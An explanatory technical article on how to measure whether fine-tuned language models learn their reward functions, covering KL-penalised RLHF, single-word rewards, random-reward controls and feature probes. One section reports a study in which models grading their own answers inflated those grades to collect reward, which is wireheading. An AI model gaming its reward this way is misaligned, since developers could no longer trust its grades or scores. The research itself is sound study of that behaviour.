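# Measuring whether fine-tuned language models learn rewards from training feedback in controlled settings

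## What it means for a language model to learn a reward

A language model is a neural network that takes some text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. It writes by drawing one token after another from these probabilities. Developers first train the network to predict large amounts of existing text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further for a particular purpose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's outputs, and a second network learns to predict their choices. The second network gives each output a number, the reward, and further training makes the model more likely to produce high-reward outputs. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as one of several stages in current practice, alongside training that rewards outputs a program can verify,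 such as correct answers in mathematics.

Fine-tuned models usually score higher than they did before, but a higher score does not show what the model learned. It may have learned one habit that earns reward, it may have learned something close to the whole rule that determines the rewards, or it may have come to act on an idea of what earns reward. To tell these apart, researchers need to know the rule, so they build small settings in which they choose it. In one 2023 experiment, for example, every word has a fixed value.

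### From a score to a changed model

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and the team used these rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. The difference between two answers' numbers estimates the log odds that a contractor would prefer one to the other. Finally, the team trained the language model to produce answers that receive higher numbers. The policy is the model being trained, the base model is the same model before reward training, and the reward function is the rule that assigns the number.

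In each round of this last step, the policy samples an output *y* for a prompt *x*, the reward function returns *r*(*x*, *y*), and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make outputs like *y* more or less probable. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), in which another network estimates the policy's expected reward. The advantage is the actual reward minus this estimate. As Lambert explains, PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one. It limits these changes using the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability under the policy that generated the output. Once this ratio rises above 1 + ε for a token with a positive advantage, or falls below 1 − ε for a token with a negative one, the token contributes nothing more to the update. Only sampled outputs receive a score, so training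 provides no direct information about the value of a word that the policy never writes.

### The objective and its optimum

RLHF does not maximise reward alone. For a given prompt the objective is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

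The first term is the average reward of the policy π. The KL divergence is zero when the policy and the base model give every output the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. The coefficient β sets how much extra reward is needed to offset a given divergence. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this objective to the theory of optimal control. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used it in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) to train GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, on human judgements.

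Without the penalty the best policy is useless as a language model. It puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would be so even if the reward function captured human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

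where *Z*(*x*) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. One takes the base model's probability for each output, multiplies it by the exponential of reward over β, and rescales.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives a short proof. Solving the formula for the reward yields *r* = β log(π\*/π_base) + β log *Z*. Putting this in place of *r* in the objective gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

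The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so *J* reaches its maximum only when π equals π\*. Average reward minus the penalty therefore measures how close a policy is to the optimum, but average reward alone does not. For this reason, *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) recommends using this quantity to compare training methods.

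The optimal policy matters for the question of learning because its probabilities, compared with the base model's, reflect every difference in reward. If two outputs are equally probable under the base model and their rewards differ by 1, the optimal policy makes the higher-reward output e^(1/β) times as probable as the other, which is about 2.7 times at β = 1 and 22,000 times at β = 0.1. Real training stops short of this optimum because PPO works from samples and finds it only approximately, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, and because an output with zero probability under the base model keeps zero probability however high its reward.

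### Three things the claim can mean

"The model learned the reward" can mean that the fine-tuned model's outputs score higher on average than the base model's. Anyone with the reward function can check this by sampling outputs from both models and scoring them.

Learning a reward can also mean storing its values. Someone who had never seen the reward function could then recover those values, or at least their order, from the network's internal activity or its output probabilities. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can fail. In its example, "precious" counts as a positive word in the reward function, but the fine-tuned model's internal activity indicates a negative one.

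Saying that a model has learned a reward can also mean that its behaviour depends on what it believes earns reward, so changing the belief changes the behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the degree of this dependence reward-seeking. A model can score highly without it. They give the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right through the level instead.

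A toy example shows how the three differ. A model answers every prompt with one of five words, each with probability 0.2. Training then changes one number in the network, so that the last layer adds a constant of about 4.56 to the score of "great" before converting scores into probabilities. The table compares this shortcut with the optimal policy for β = 1.

| Word | Reward | Base model | Shortcut | Optimal policy |
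|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 3 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.654 |
| good | 2 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.241 |
| fine | 1 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.089 |
| dull | −1 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.012 |
| awful | −2 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| *Average reward* | | 0.60 | 2.88 | 2.51 |

The shortcut raises the average reward from 0.60 to 2.88, out of a possible 3, so the claim about scores is true. Yet "good" and "awful" have the same probability although their rewards differ by 4, and everything the network computes before that last addition is the same as before training. The only information about the reward function that the model has gained is which word scores highest. Its output does not depend on a belief about the scorer either. When the model is told that the scorer now rewards "awful", it still writes "great" 96% of the time.

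The optimal policy earns less reward on average than the shortcut, but it scores higher once the penalty is subtracted (1.81 against 1.49). Anyone who knows β can calculate all the differences between the five values from the optimal policy's probabilities. However, neither policy responds to new information about the scorer, so a model can store the values without acting on any belief about them.

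### Why human preferences leave the question open

Nobody can make this comparison in ordinary RLHF, because the true rewards aren't available. People don't have a fixed value in mind for each text, and they disagree with one another. The contractors of Ouyang and colleagues agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. Reward models predicted the preferences of the labellers they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four texts, they agreed with one another in about 60% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. On a task about positive sentiment, they agreed with their hired labellers in only 38% of cases.

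The reward model of Ouyang and colleagues has six billion parameters. Researchers can compute its score for any text, and in that narrow sense they know the reward used in training, but they can't write down which properties of a text raise its score. If the trained policy then does something odd, the cause may lie in the labellers' judgements, in the reward model's fit to those judgements, or in what the policy learned from the reward model.

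In the summarisation experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, GPT-2 trained on 60,000 human labels copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of cases, respectively. The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had given no instruction about copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. They also suspected that some labellers checked for copied sentences because that was quick. The policy had therefore either learned accuracy imperfectly or learned the labellers' shortcut very well. The data cannot show which, because nobody knows what the labellers were rewarding.

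The same team also ran a test with a known reward. It trained a classifier to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews, and used the classifier's log odds that a text is positive as the reward for continuing passages from books. Because the team could compute this reward for any text, it could also estimate the optimal policy's reward by sampling many continuations from the base model and reweighting each by exp(*r*/β). Such an estimate isn't available for RLHF on human judgements. Policies trained on two million continuations got clearly less reward than the optimal policy at the same KL divergence, and longer training closed most of the gap.

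Nobody can list the values a classifier assigns, because it is a neural network. If the reward is instead an explicit table of word values, researchers can compare each recovered value with the true one. They can also choose values that there is no reason to expect in the base model, and train a second copy on a different table to see whether the recovered values change with it. However, this setup is less realistic. Ziegler and colleagues designed the classifier reward to reflect some of the complexity of human judgement, and labellers still preferred the model trained on real human feedback in 77% of cases. A result about word values may not carry over to preferences that are much harder to describe.

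### Activations, features, autoencoders and probes

Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes a text. They change with each input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. The version of GPT-2 in the main experiments of Ziegler and colleagues has 36 layers and represents each token by 1,280 numbers at each layer, so it computes tens of thousands of activations per token. The claim about stored values is partly about these activations.

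A feature is a direction in activation space that researchers take to represent one concept, such as positive sentiment. The further a token's activations extend along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Individual units rarely match single concepts. Marks and colleagues describe the obstacle as superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. This works well enough when few of the features occur together. Someone who inspects the activations one unit at a time could therefore miss the reward even if it is represented there.

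A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to pull such features apart. It takes an activation vector *a*, passes it through a layer of hidden units, and rebuilds the vector from the few units that are active:

$$\hat a = W_D\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_E\,a+b),\qquad \text{loss}=\|a-\hat a\|_2^2+\alpha\,\|\mathrm{ReLU}(W_E\,a+b)\|_1$$

*W_E*, *W_D* and *b* are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first part of the loss penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes activity in the hidden units, and α sets the balance between them. Training therefore favours solutions in which a few units account for each input, and researchers interpret those units as features. The features they find depend on how many hidden units they allow, so a unit that appears in autoencoders of different sizes is better evidence of a real feature than one that appears in only one.

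A probe is a small model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some quantity from another model's activations. To look for a reward, they collect activations *a* for many words whose reward they know, fit weights *w* and a constant *c* so that *w*·*a* + *c* approximates the reward, and test the fit on held-out words. A good fit shows that the activations contain information about the reward, but not that the policy uses it or that reward training put it there. Ziegler and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models trained only to generate text can learn to classify sentiment from very few labelled examples. A probe that finds a high value for "great" in a fine-tuned model may therefore be detecting what the model already knew about English before fine-tuning, and only running the same probe on the base model can rule that out.

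### Comparing a recovered ranking with the true one

Suppose that some method returns the order good, great, fine, awful, dull for the five words of the toy case. The true order is great, good, fine, dull, awful. Kendall's tau measures the agreement by going through the pairs. Five words make ten pairs; the two orders agree on eight of them and disagree on great–good and dull–awful, so

$$\tau=\frac{8-2}{10}=0.6$$

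Tau is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders, and 0 on average for random orders. It ignores the size of the differences, so it would stay at 0.6 if "great" were worth 300 instead of 3. In the simplest version, a tied pair counts as neither an agreement nor a disagreement. The shortcut policy correctly ranks "great" above the other four words but ties those four with one another, which gives four agreements, six ties and a tau of 0.4. Short lists can also produce high values by chance. Of the 120 possible orders of five words, 14 have a tau of 0.6 or more, so a random order reaches that level about 12% of the time.

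## Rewarding a model for producing one chosen word

The simplest reward function gives 1 to any text that contains a chosen word and 0 to all others. The average reward is then the hit rate, the share of the model's texts that contain the word. The model has only one fact to learn, so this setting cannot show whether a model stores a range of values. It does allow exact measurement of reward maximisation, meaning how close a policy comes to the highest average reward attainable under its training objective.

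### The words and how often GPT-2 writes them

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, trained GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) to produce a chosen word, with a separate training run for each of nine words. The base model writes "US", the most common of them, in 7 of every 1,000 texts, "China" in 4, "Canada" in 2 and "amazing" in 1. It writes "restaurant" and "Paris" in about 1 in 2,000 texts, and "Vampire", "Wikileaks" and "amusing" in fewer than 1 in 10,000. Four other tasks used word lists, on kitchens, fantasy, politics and computers, and gave reward 1 to any text with at least one word from the list. Another four used classifier rewards, such as "very positive", for a total of 17 tasks.

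Two later studies by overlapping teams kept this design. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) used "amazing", "WikiLeaks" and two word lists as targets. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) used "amazing", "restaurant", "amusing" and "Wikileaks".

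The base frequencies reported in the three studies differ, sometimes by a factor of ten. For "Wikileaks", Khalifa and colleagues report 8 in 100,000, Go and colleagues 8 in a million, and Korbak and colleagues 1 in 100,000. For "amazing", the first two teams report 1 in 1,000 and the third 1 in 10,000. When Khalifa's team drew a million texts from GPT-2 small for a separate test, 4.6 in 1,000 contained "amazing". Some variation is expected, because longer texts are more likely to contain the word and the sampling method also affects the frequency. But the base frequency determines how well the best possible policy can do, and a tenfold error changes that considerably.

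### The highest attainable hit rate

Suppose the base model writes the word in a share *p* of its texts, and training includes the KL penalty. Under the optimal policy, texts with the word gain a factor of e^(1/β) before rescaling and the others keep a factor of 1, so its hit rate is

$$h^*=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

The table gives this rate for three words at three values of β, and includes both published frequencies for "Wikileaks". The last column gives the smallest KL divergence from the base model for a policy that always writes the word.

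| Word | Base frequency | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | Least KL for a 100% hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 7 in 1,000 | 5% | 51% | 99% | 5.0 |
| amazing | 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | 13% | 96% | 6.9 |
| Wikileaks (Khalifa and colleagues) | 8 in 100,000 | 0.06% | 1.2% | 64% | 9.4 |
| Wikileaks (Go and colleagues) | 8 in 1,000,000 | 0.006% | 0.1% | 15% | 11.7 |

A hit rate of 0.7% for "amazing" is the best the objective allows at β = 0.5, but at β = 0.1 it would mean that training had hardly begun to work. A low reward is therefore evidence of failed learning only if it falls short of the attainable reward for that word and β.

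As β falls, the optimal policy switches abruptly from rarely writing the word to nearly always writing it. The optimal hit rate passes 50% when β is about 1/(−ln *p*), which is 0.145 for "amazing" and 0.106 for "Wikileaks" at the higher of its two frequencies. Halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the hit rate for "amazing" from 13% to 96%. When the reward is for a single word, β has a clear meaning because it fixes how often the optimal policy writes that word. For most other rewards, Korbak and colleagues' complaint that β is a setting "without a clear meaning" is fair.

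A policy can also produce the rewarded word too often. At β = 0.2, the optimal policy for "amazing" has a reward minus penalty of about 0.03. A policy with a 96% hit rate has a divergence of at least 6.46 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural), so it scores at most 0.96 − 0.2 × 6.46, or about −0.33. The untrained base model scores higher, at 0.001, so ranking the three policies by hit rate alone would put the worst one first.

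### The least change that produces the word

The last column of the table follows from a short calculation. Let π_w be the base model restricted to texts with the word: it gives each such text its base probability divided by *p*, and every other text zero. For any policy π that always writes the word,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_w)-\ln p$$

The first term on the right is never negative, so the divergence is at least −ln *p*, and only π_w reaches that minimum. Khalifa and colleagues state this as a special case of a Pythagorean identity, in which the restricted model corresponds to the nearest point on a plane.

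Any divergence from the base model above −ln *p* is change that the reward did not require. Suppose a policy always produces the same 25-token text containing "amazing", which gives it a hit rate of 100%. If the base model gives the tokens of that text an average probability of 0.2 (a geometric mean), the policy's divergence is −25 ln 0.2, or about 40 nats. Only 6.9 of these were needed to always produce the word. The other 33 come from no longer producing any other text that contains it.

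Many policies write the word only some of the time. With a hit rate *h*, the least possible divergence is

$$h\ln\frac{h}{p}+(1-h)\ln\frac{1-h}{1-p}$$

and the excess over this value again measures unneeded change. This gives two numbers for any trained policy: how much of the attainable reward it earns, and how much it changed beyond what that reward cost.

When a model is rewarded for producing any word on a list, reward and divergence may not show whether it has learned the whole list. Suppose a list has two words that never appear in the same text, with base frequencies of 3 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000. The optimal policy raises both frequencies by the same factor, which keeps their ratio at three to one. A policy that has learned only the more common word can earn the same reward, with a minimum divergence of 5.8 nats, compared with 5.5 for the full list. That 0.3-nat gap is easy to miss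 in a noisy estimate, so telling the two policies apart requires counting each word separately.

### Maximising reward or matching a distribution

The studies compare methods that optimize different objectives. REINFORCE, the oldest, samples texts from the policy and adjusts the weights to make each text more probable in proportion to its reward. It has no KL penalty, so any policy that always writes the word is optimal, however strange its texts. The second method, the PPO procedure of Ziegler and colleagues, subtracts this penalty from the reward.

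Distribution matching begins by writing down the policy it wants. For a single word Khalifa and colleagues choose π_w, the base model restricted to texts with the word, because it satisfies the requirement with the least change. They can compute the relative probability of any two texts under π_w, but they cannot sample from it directly, so they train a policy to approximate it. In the basic version, the algorithm samples a text *x* from the current policy and raises its probability with weight

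$$\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(x)\,b(x)}{\pi(x)}$$

where *b*(*x*) is 1 if the text contains the word and 0 otherwise. On the first step the policy is the base model, the weight is just *b*(*x*), and the update is the same as in REINFORCE. The methods then part ways. When the policy has made a text a million times as probable as it was under the base model, REINFORCE still gives it a weight of 1, while the weight in distribution matching has dropped to one millionth. Overproducing a text thus weakens the push towards it.

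Khalifa and colleagues sample from a separate copy of the model instead, and replace it with the trained policy whenever the policy is closer to the target than the copy is. This speeds up training most for rare words, because the original GPT-2 seldom produces examples containing them.

The weight above is never negative, and a text without the word has no direct effect on the update. Korbak and colleagues subtract a baseline from the weight, a technique from reinforcement learning. The baseline is a constant that reduces noise in the update without changing its average. For a single word, it equals *p*. The update now slightly lowers the probability of texts without the word, and of texts that the policy already produces more than 1/*p* times as often as the base model.

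Distribution matching starts from a whole distribution, so it can also target proportions, which no reward for individual texts can express. Khalifa's team took a GPT-2 model trained on biographies and set a target of half its texts being about women. The share rose from 7% to about 36%.

### What training achieved

All three studies measure the hit rate and the divergence from the base model, and estimate the divergence from the target and the diversity of the texts. The first two measure diversity with Distinct-*n*, which falls when a text repeats its own words, and Self-BLEU, which rises when the texts in a sample resemble one another.

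REINFORCE reached high hit rates fastest. Its texts for "Wikileaks" mostly alternate that word with "from", "of" and "by". For "Vampire", Khalifa and colleagues show strings containing little besides the word, one of which appeared 1,576 times in their sample. These texts resemble the output of a policy that has raised one word's score at every position, whether or not it fits there.

PPO with the penalty earned slightly more reward than distribution matching on average over the 17 tasks, but its texts were less diverse and its training was less stable. On five tasks it collapsed into repeating a few texts. Under the "very positive" classifier, two sentences made up 7,978 of 10,000 samples, and the more common one was a thank-you to readers for supporting journalism. Distribution matching stayed closest to GPT-2 and kept the most variety, though its average hit rate was below 100% and still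 rising when training stopped. Korbak and colleagues found the same pattern on their six comparable tasks. They did not report error bars across repeated runs, which would have been useful because they found PPO so unstable.

Hit rates averaged over tasks are hard to interpret because the optimal rate depends on the word. At β = 0.2, an optimal policy would write "US" in 51% of its texts and "Wikileaks" in about 1%. At β = 0.1, the value Go and colleagues used in a separate sentiment task, an optimal policy would average 65% across their four words.

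None of the eight PPO samples for "Wikileaks" in Khalifa's study contains the word. PPO may have failed, but a policy that had learned the reward could also produce this result. Training began with β = 0.2, where the optimal hit rate is 1.2%, and at that rate eight samples would all lack the word about nine times in ten. The settings also include a target divergence of 6 nats, and this version of PPO adjusts β during training to approach that target. A policy at exactly 6 nats could write "Wikileaks" in about 70% of its texts, so the word should have appeared if the adjustment had finished. The word's rarity alone doesn't explain its absence, because REINFORCE found it using the same batches of 256 texts. Eight samples are too few to tell whether the policy learned nothing or was near the optimum for a β that was still too high. The hit rate over a few thousand texts, together with the final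 β, could distinguish these cases.

### Why distribution matching falls short of 100%

Every text in distribution matching's target contains the chosen word, so the penalty can't explain a hit rate below 100%. Khalifa and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 has trouble representing the target, and they tested this without any reward. They spent about 48 hours sampling the million texts mentioned above and kept the 4,600 that contained "amazing", which are samples from the target itself. They held back 500 for validation and trained GPT-2 to imitate the rest. When the model fitted the held-out texts best, only 56% of its own texts contained the word. Further training raised the hit rate, but by then the model was memorising its examples.

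The task is awkward because GPT-2 writes from left to right. To match the target, it must multiply the probability of each next token by the base model's chance of producing the word somewhere in the text after that token, divided by the same chance before it. This slightly favours openings that suit the word early in a text, but must make the word almost certain near the end if it has not yet appeared. A model that has learned which word earns reward may still make these adjustments poorly. However, 4,100 training texts is not many, and a larger set might have moved the best point well above 56%.

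Noise in training is also part of the answer. When the rewarded word was "amazing", Korbak and colleagues reached a hit rate of 50% after a million samples using the baseline and batches of 256. They never reached 50% with the same batch size and no baseline. With the baseline and batches of 2,048, it took four million samples.

Go and colleagues traced the noise to the measure of distance that the algorithm minimises. Distribution matching as described so far minimises the forward KL, KL(π_w‖π), whereas RLHF minimises the reverse KL, which puts the policy first. Their method works with either of these and with many other measures, each of which weights the sampled texts differently. For "Wikileaks", which appears in 8 in a million texts at the start of training, the forward KL initially gives a text with the word a weight of 125,000 and every other text a weight of 0, so the update depends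 almost entirely on whether a batch contains the word. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure, uses a logarithm of the ratio behind those weights, which gives about 11 for texts with the word and −0.7 for the rest.

On the four words, the forward KL did worse than every alternative, even when the team measured success by the forward KL. The strict target gives zero probability to texts without the word, which makes the reverse KL infinite, so the team could use the reverse KL only with the softer target of RLHF. Across all their tasks, the reverse KL tended to produce high scores with little variety, the forward KL tended to produce lower scores with more variety, and Jensen–Shannon fell in between. In a further test, they chose a target that the policy's architecture could match exactly, and the forward KL still did worse. So at least part of the shortfall comes from the training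 method, and a hit rate below 100% doesn't by itself show that the model failed to learn the rule.

### When the rewarded word is the model's own grade

The chosen word can be a grade instead of an arbitrary word like "amazing". In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), models answered a question, graded their own answer, and received that grade as the reward. Wireheading means obtaining reward by controlling how it is measured instead of doing the task. This is formally still a single-word reward, because a policy that always writes the top grade gets the maximum reward whatever its answer was.

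The experiment covered two models and three tasks. Models whose own grades set their reward began to grade themselves far more generously, without a matching gain in accuracy. The effect was strongest in summarisation, where there is no single right answer. In a comparison condition, the models still graded themselves but the grades did not determine the reward, and the inflation was much smaller. This comparison links the inflation to the reward, since practice at grading might by itself have raised the grades.

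The formula for the optimal policy predicts roughly this outcome. Suppose the base model answers correctly half the time and gives the top grade to 80% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones, so 70% of all answers get it. Only the top grade earns reward, and β is 0.1. The optimal policy gives the top grade almost every time, and its accuracy rises from 50% to 57%. Accuracy rises because the policy shifts towards answers that the base model already tended to grade highly, and those are somewhat more often correct. If the base model graded right and wrong answers equally, accuracy would stay at 50%. Grades are probably least informative for tasks like summarisation, which would fit the result. However, the calculation assumes perfect training.

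Such a model has learned its reward extremely well by this section's measures. The developer wanted correct answers, but the reward function depended only on the grade.

### Random rewards as a control

A randomly assigned reward serves as a control, like a placebo in a drug trial, because a model may change during training for reasons unrelated to what is rewarded. On average, a random reward should not change the model, since every text has the same expected reward. The optimal policy is therefore the base model, and the average update is zero by the identity Korbak and colleagues use to justify their baseline.

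Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems using different rewards. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 29.1 percentage points. Rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4 points, and rewarding incorrect answers by 24.1. The same training often had no effect on models from the Llama and OLMo families. The team noticed that Qwen often reasons by writing computer code that it never runs, and tends to be more accurate when it does. Such code appeared in 65% of its answers before training and over 90% afterwards, even with uninformative rewards.

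The team attributes the gain from random rewards to clipping, which PPO also uses to limit changes in a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024 before its updates stop. A token at 0.85 would have to reach 1.02, which is impossible, so clipping never stops its rise but does stop its fall at 0.68. Random increases and decreases then no longer cancel out, and the policy drifts towards whatever it already did most. When the team removed clipping, they saw no reliable gain from random rewards.

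Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suggested that the gains may reflect memorisation. Qwen2.5 could complete many MATH-500 problems from a fragment of the text, which suggests that it had seen them before. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. The two explanations are compatible, since a drift towards existing habits could also make a model more likely to recite memorised answers. Random rewards can bring out what a model has already learned, but these results give little sign that they teach it anything new.

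A rise in the measured quantity is therefore not enough to show that a model learned a reward. If Shao's team had run only the version that rewarded correct answers, the 29.1-point gain would have looked like the effect of rewarding correctness, but about three quarters of that gain also appeared under rewards that carried no information. A second run can control for this by using the same model, algorithm and number of steps, but giving equally frequent rewards at random.

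This problem is less likely to affect experiments with single-word rewards than those with mathematics. A drift towards common behaviour should make "Wikileaks" rarer, so it can't explain the word's rise from 8 in 100,000 texts to most of them. Training on nine different words also allows nine checks that only the rewarded word becomes much more common. The risk is greater when the rewarded behaviour is already common in the base model, as it may be with a reward for positive words.

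## Rewarding a model by a table of word values

A model has far more to learn from a table that gives each word its own value than from a reward for one chosen word. In the first version of their paper, from October 2023, Marks and colleagues fine-tuned three models on such a table and then looked for signs of the table inside them. The models had 70, 160 and 410 million parameters and came from Pythia, a family of open language models. The team gave them the beginnings of film reviews from IMDb and used PPO to reward completions with positive words.

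### The table and the reward

The word values come from VADER, a tool for measuring sentiment in social media posts. According to VADER's *Resources and Dataset Descriptions*, ten people rated more than 9,000 words, abbreviations and emoticons from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). The developers kept the entries with a nonzero average rating and a standard deviation below 2.5, which left just over 7,500. Marks and colleagues use this list as their utility table and assign a value of 0 to any word outside it.

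The reward for a text *s* is

$$r(s)=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{w\in s}V(w),\,-10,\,10\Big)$$

where *V*(*w*) is the table value of the word *w*, and "clip" replaces anything above 10 with 10 and anything below −10 with −10. The team added these limits because PPO training collapsed without them.

In the text "The acting is great and the music is good, but the ending is horrible," VADER's table gives "great" a value of 3.1, "good" 1.9 and "horrible" −2.5. If the other words have a value of 0, the sum is 2.5 and the reward is 0.5. The full VADER tool also accounts for word order and modifiers such as "extremely" and "marginally", but this reward uses only the sum of the table values. The word "good" therefore adds 1.9 to the sum in "The ending is not good", just as it does in real praise.

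### What a perfect maximiser would write

A text reaches the maximum reward of 10 when its word values add up to 50. Writing "great" 17 times is enough, since 17 × 3.1 is 52.7, and so is writing "good" 27 times. Without a KL penalty, a readable review scores no higher than either of these, and an eighteenth "great" adds nothing. A model can therefore get the maximum reward after learning the value of only one word out of 7,500, so a perfect score would be very weak evidence that it had learned the table.

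The team used a KL penalty, and the later version of the paper gives its coefficient β as 0.5. With the penalty, every word value affects the optimal policy. The table below shows how much one occurrence of a word adds to the reward and the factor by which it multiplies a text's probability before rescaling. Both figures apply as long as the total stays within the limits.

| Word | VADER value | Effect on reward | Factor at β = 0.5 |
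|---|---|---|---|
| great | 3.1 | +0.62 | 3.46 |
| good | 1.9 | +0.38 | 2.14 |
| okay | 0.9 | +0.18 | 1.43 |
| sucks | −1.5 | −0.30 | 0.55 |
| horrible | −2.5 | −0.50 | 0.37 |

If two reviews are identical except that one has "great" where the other has "horrible", the ratio of the first review's probability to the second's is 9.4 times as high under the optimal policy as under the base model. The paper does not report the trained models' average reward before and after training, so it is unknown how close they came to this optimum. Its evidence comes from the models' activations instead.

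### Looking for the table inside the model

Each layer of a Pythia model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. For every layer, the team measured the distance between the weights before and after reward training, then chose the five MLPs that had changed most, which were mostly in the later layers. The choice matters more for the larger models, since Pythia-410M has 24 layers and Pythia-160M has 12. Pythia-70M has only six, so the team left out just one of its MLPs.

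A large change in weights shows where training altered the network, but not what the network learned there. A small change elsewhere can also have a large effect. The shortcut in the five-word example changed only the last layer's score for "great", so a search confined to the MLPs would miss it.

The team then trained two sparse autoencoders on each chosen layer of both the base model and the fine-tuned model. The smaller one has as many hidden units as the layer's activations have dimensions, and the larger one has twice as many. That gives 512 and 1,024 units for Pythia-70M, and 1,024 and 2,048 for Pythia-410M. The paper doesn't give sizes for Pythia-160M. All the autoencoders learned from activations on IMDb reviews.

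Next the team looked for features that both autoencoders had found. Each hidden unit has a direction in activation space, and the cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. For every direction *d* in one autoencoder's list *D*, one finds the most similar direction in the other autoencoder's list *D′*. The average of these best matches is the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS):

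$$\mathrm{MMCS}(D,D')=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}\;\max_{d'\in D'}\frac{d\cdot d'}{\|d\|\,\|d'\|}$$

Suppose *D* contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), while *D′* contains (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The best match for (1, 0) has a similarity of 0.8 and the best match for (0, 1) has a similarity of 1, so the MMCS is 0.9. To choose individual features, the team ranked them by the similarity of their best match and kept the top ten in each layer, or 50 per model.

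Close matches are unlikely to be accidents, because in 512 dimensions the best match for a direction among 1,024 random ones has a similarity of only about 0.14. But a match means only that both autoencoders found the same pattern in the activations, and that pattern may be unrelated to the reward. The ranking also favours the features that recur most reliably over those that reward training changed. A sentiment feature that moves from eleventh place to tenth enters the list and can raise the model's score, even though the model represents sentiment just as before.

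The team then used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe the 50 features. For each feature, they ran the first 50 tokens of many reviews through the model and picked the five reviews that activated the feature most. GPT-4 received their tokens, along with the feature's activation on each token, and wrote a short description of what the feature seemed to detect. The procedure includes a check in which GPT-4 predicts the activations from its description, and the correlation between the predicted and real activations measures how well the description fits.

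Finally, the team looked up each description's words in VADER's table and added up the absolute values of the numbers listed there. A description such as "activates on the words great and good" scores 5.0, "activates on the word horrible" scores 2.5, and a description with no VADER words scores 0.

### Scores before and after reward training

The total rose in all three models.

| Model | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Increase |
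|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 58.1 | 90.9 | 56% |
| Pythia-160M | 43.4 | 68.1 | 57% |
| Pythia-410M | 58.5 | 80.6 | 38% |

Marks and colleagues take this to suggest that the fine-tuned models represent the table better than the base models do. They call the score a proxy and warn that it may not match how well a model performs against the table.

The base models, which had never received a reward, already scored between 64% and 73% as high as the fine-tuned models. VADER's values record how positive or negative English words usually are, and a model can learn much of that from ordinary text. The increases are also small. Pythia-70M's extra 32.8 points are equivalent to about 11 more mentions of "great" across 50 descriptions, so a handful of differently worded descriptions could account for much of the increase.

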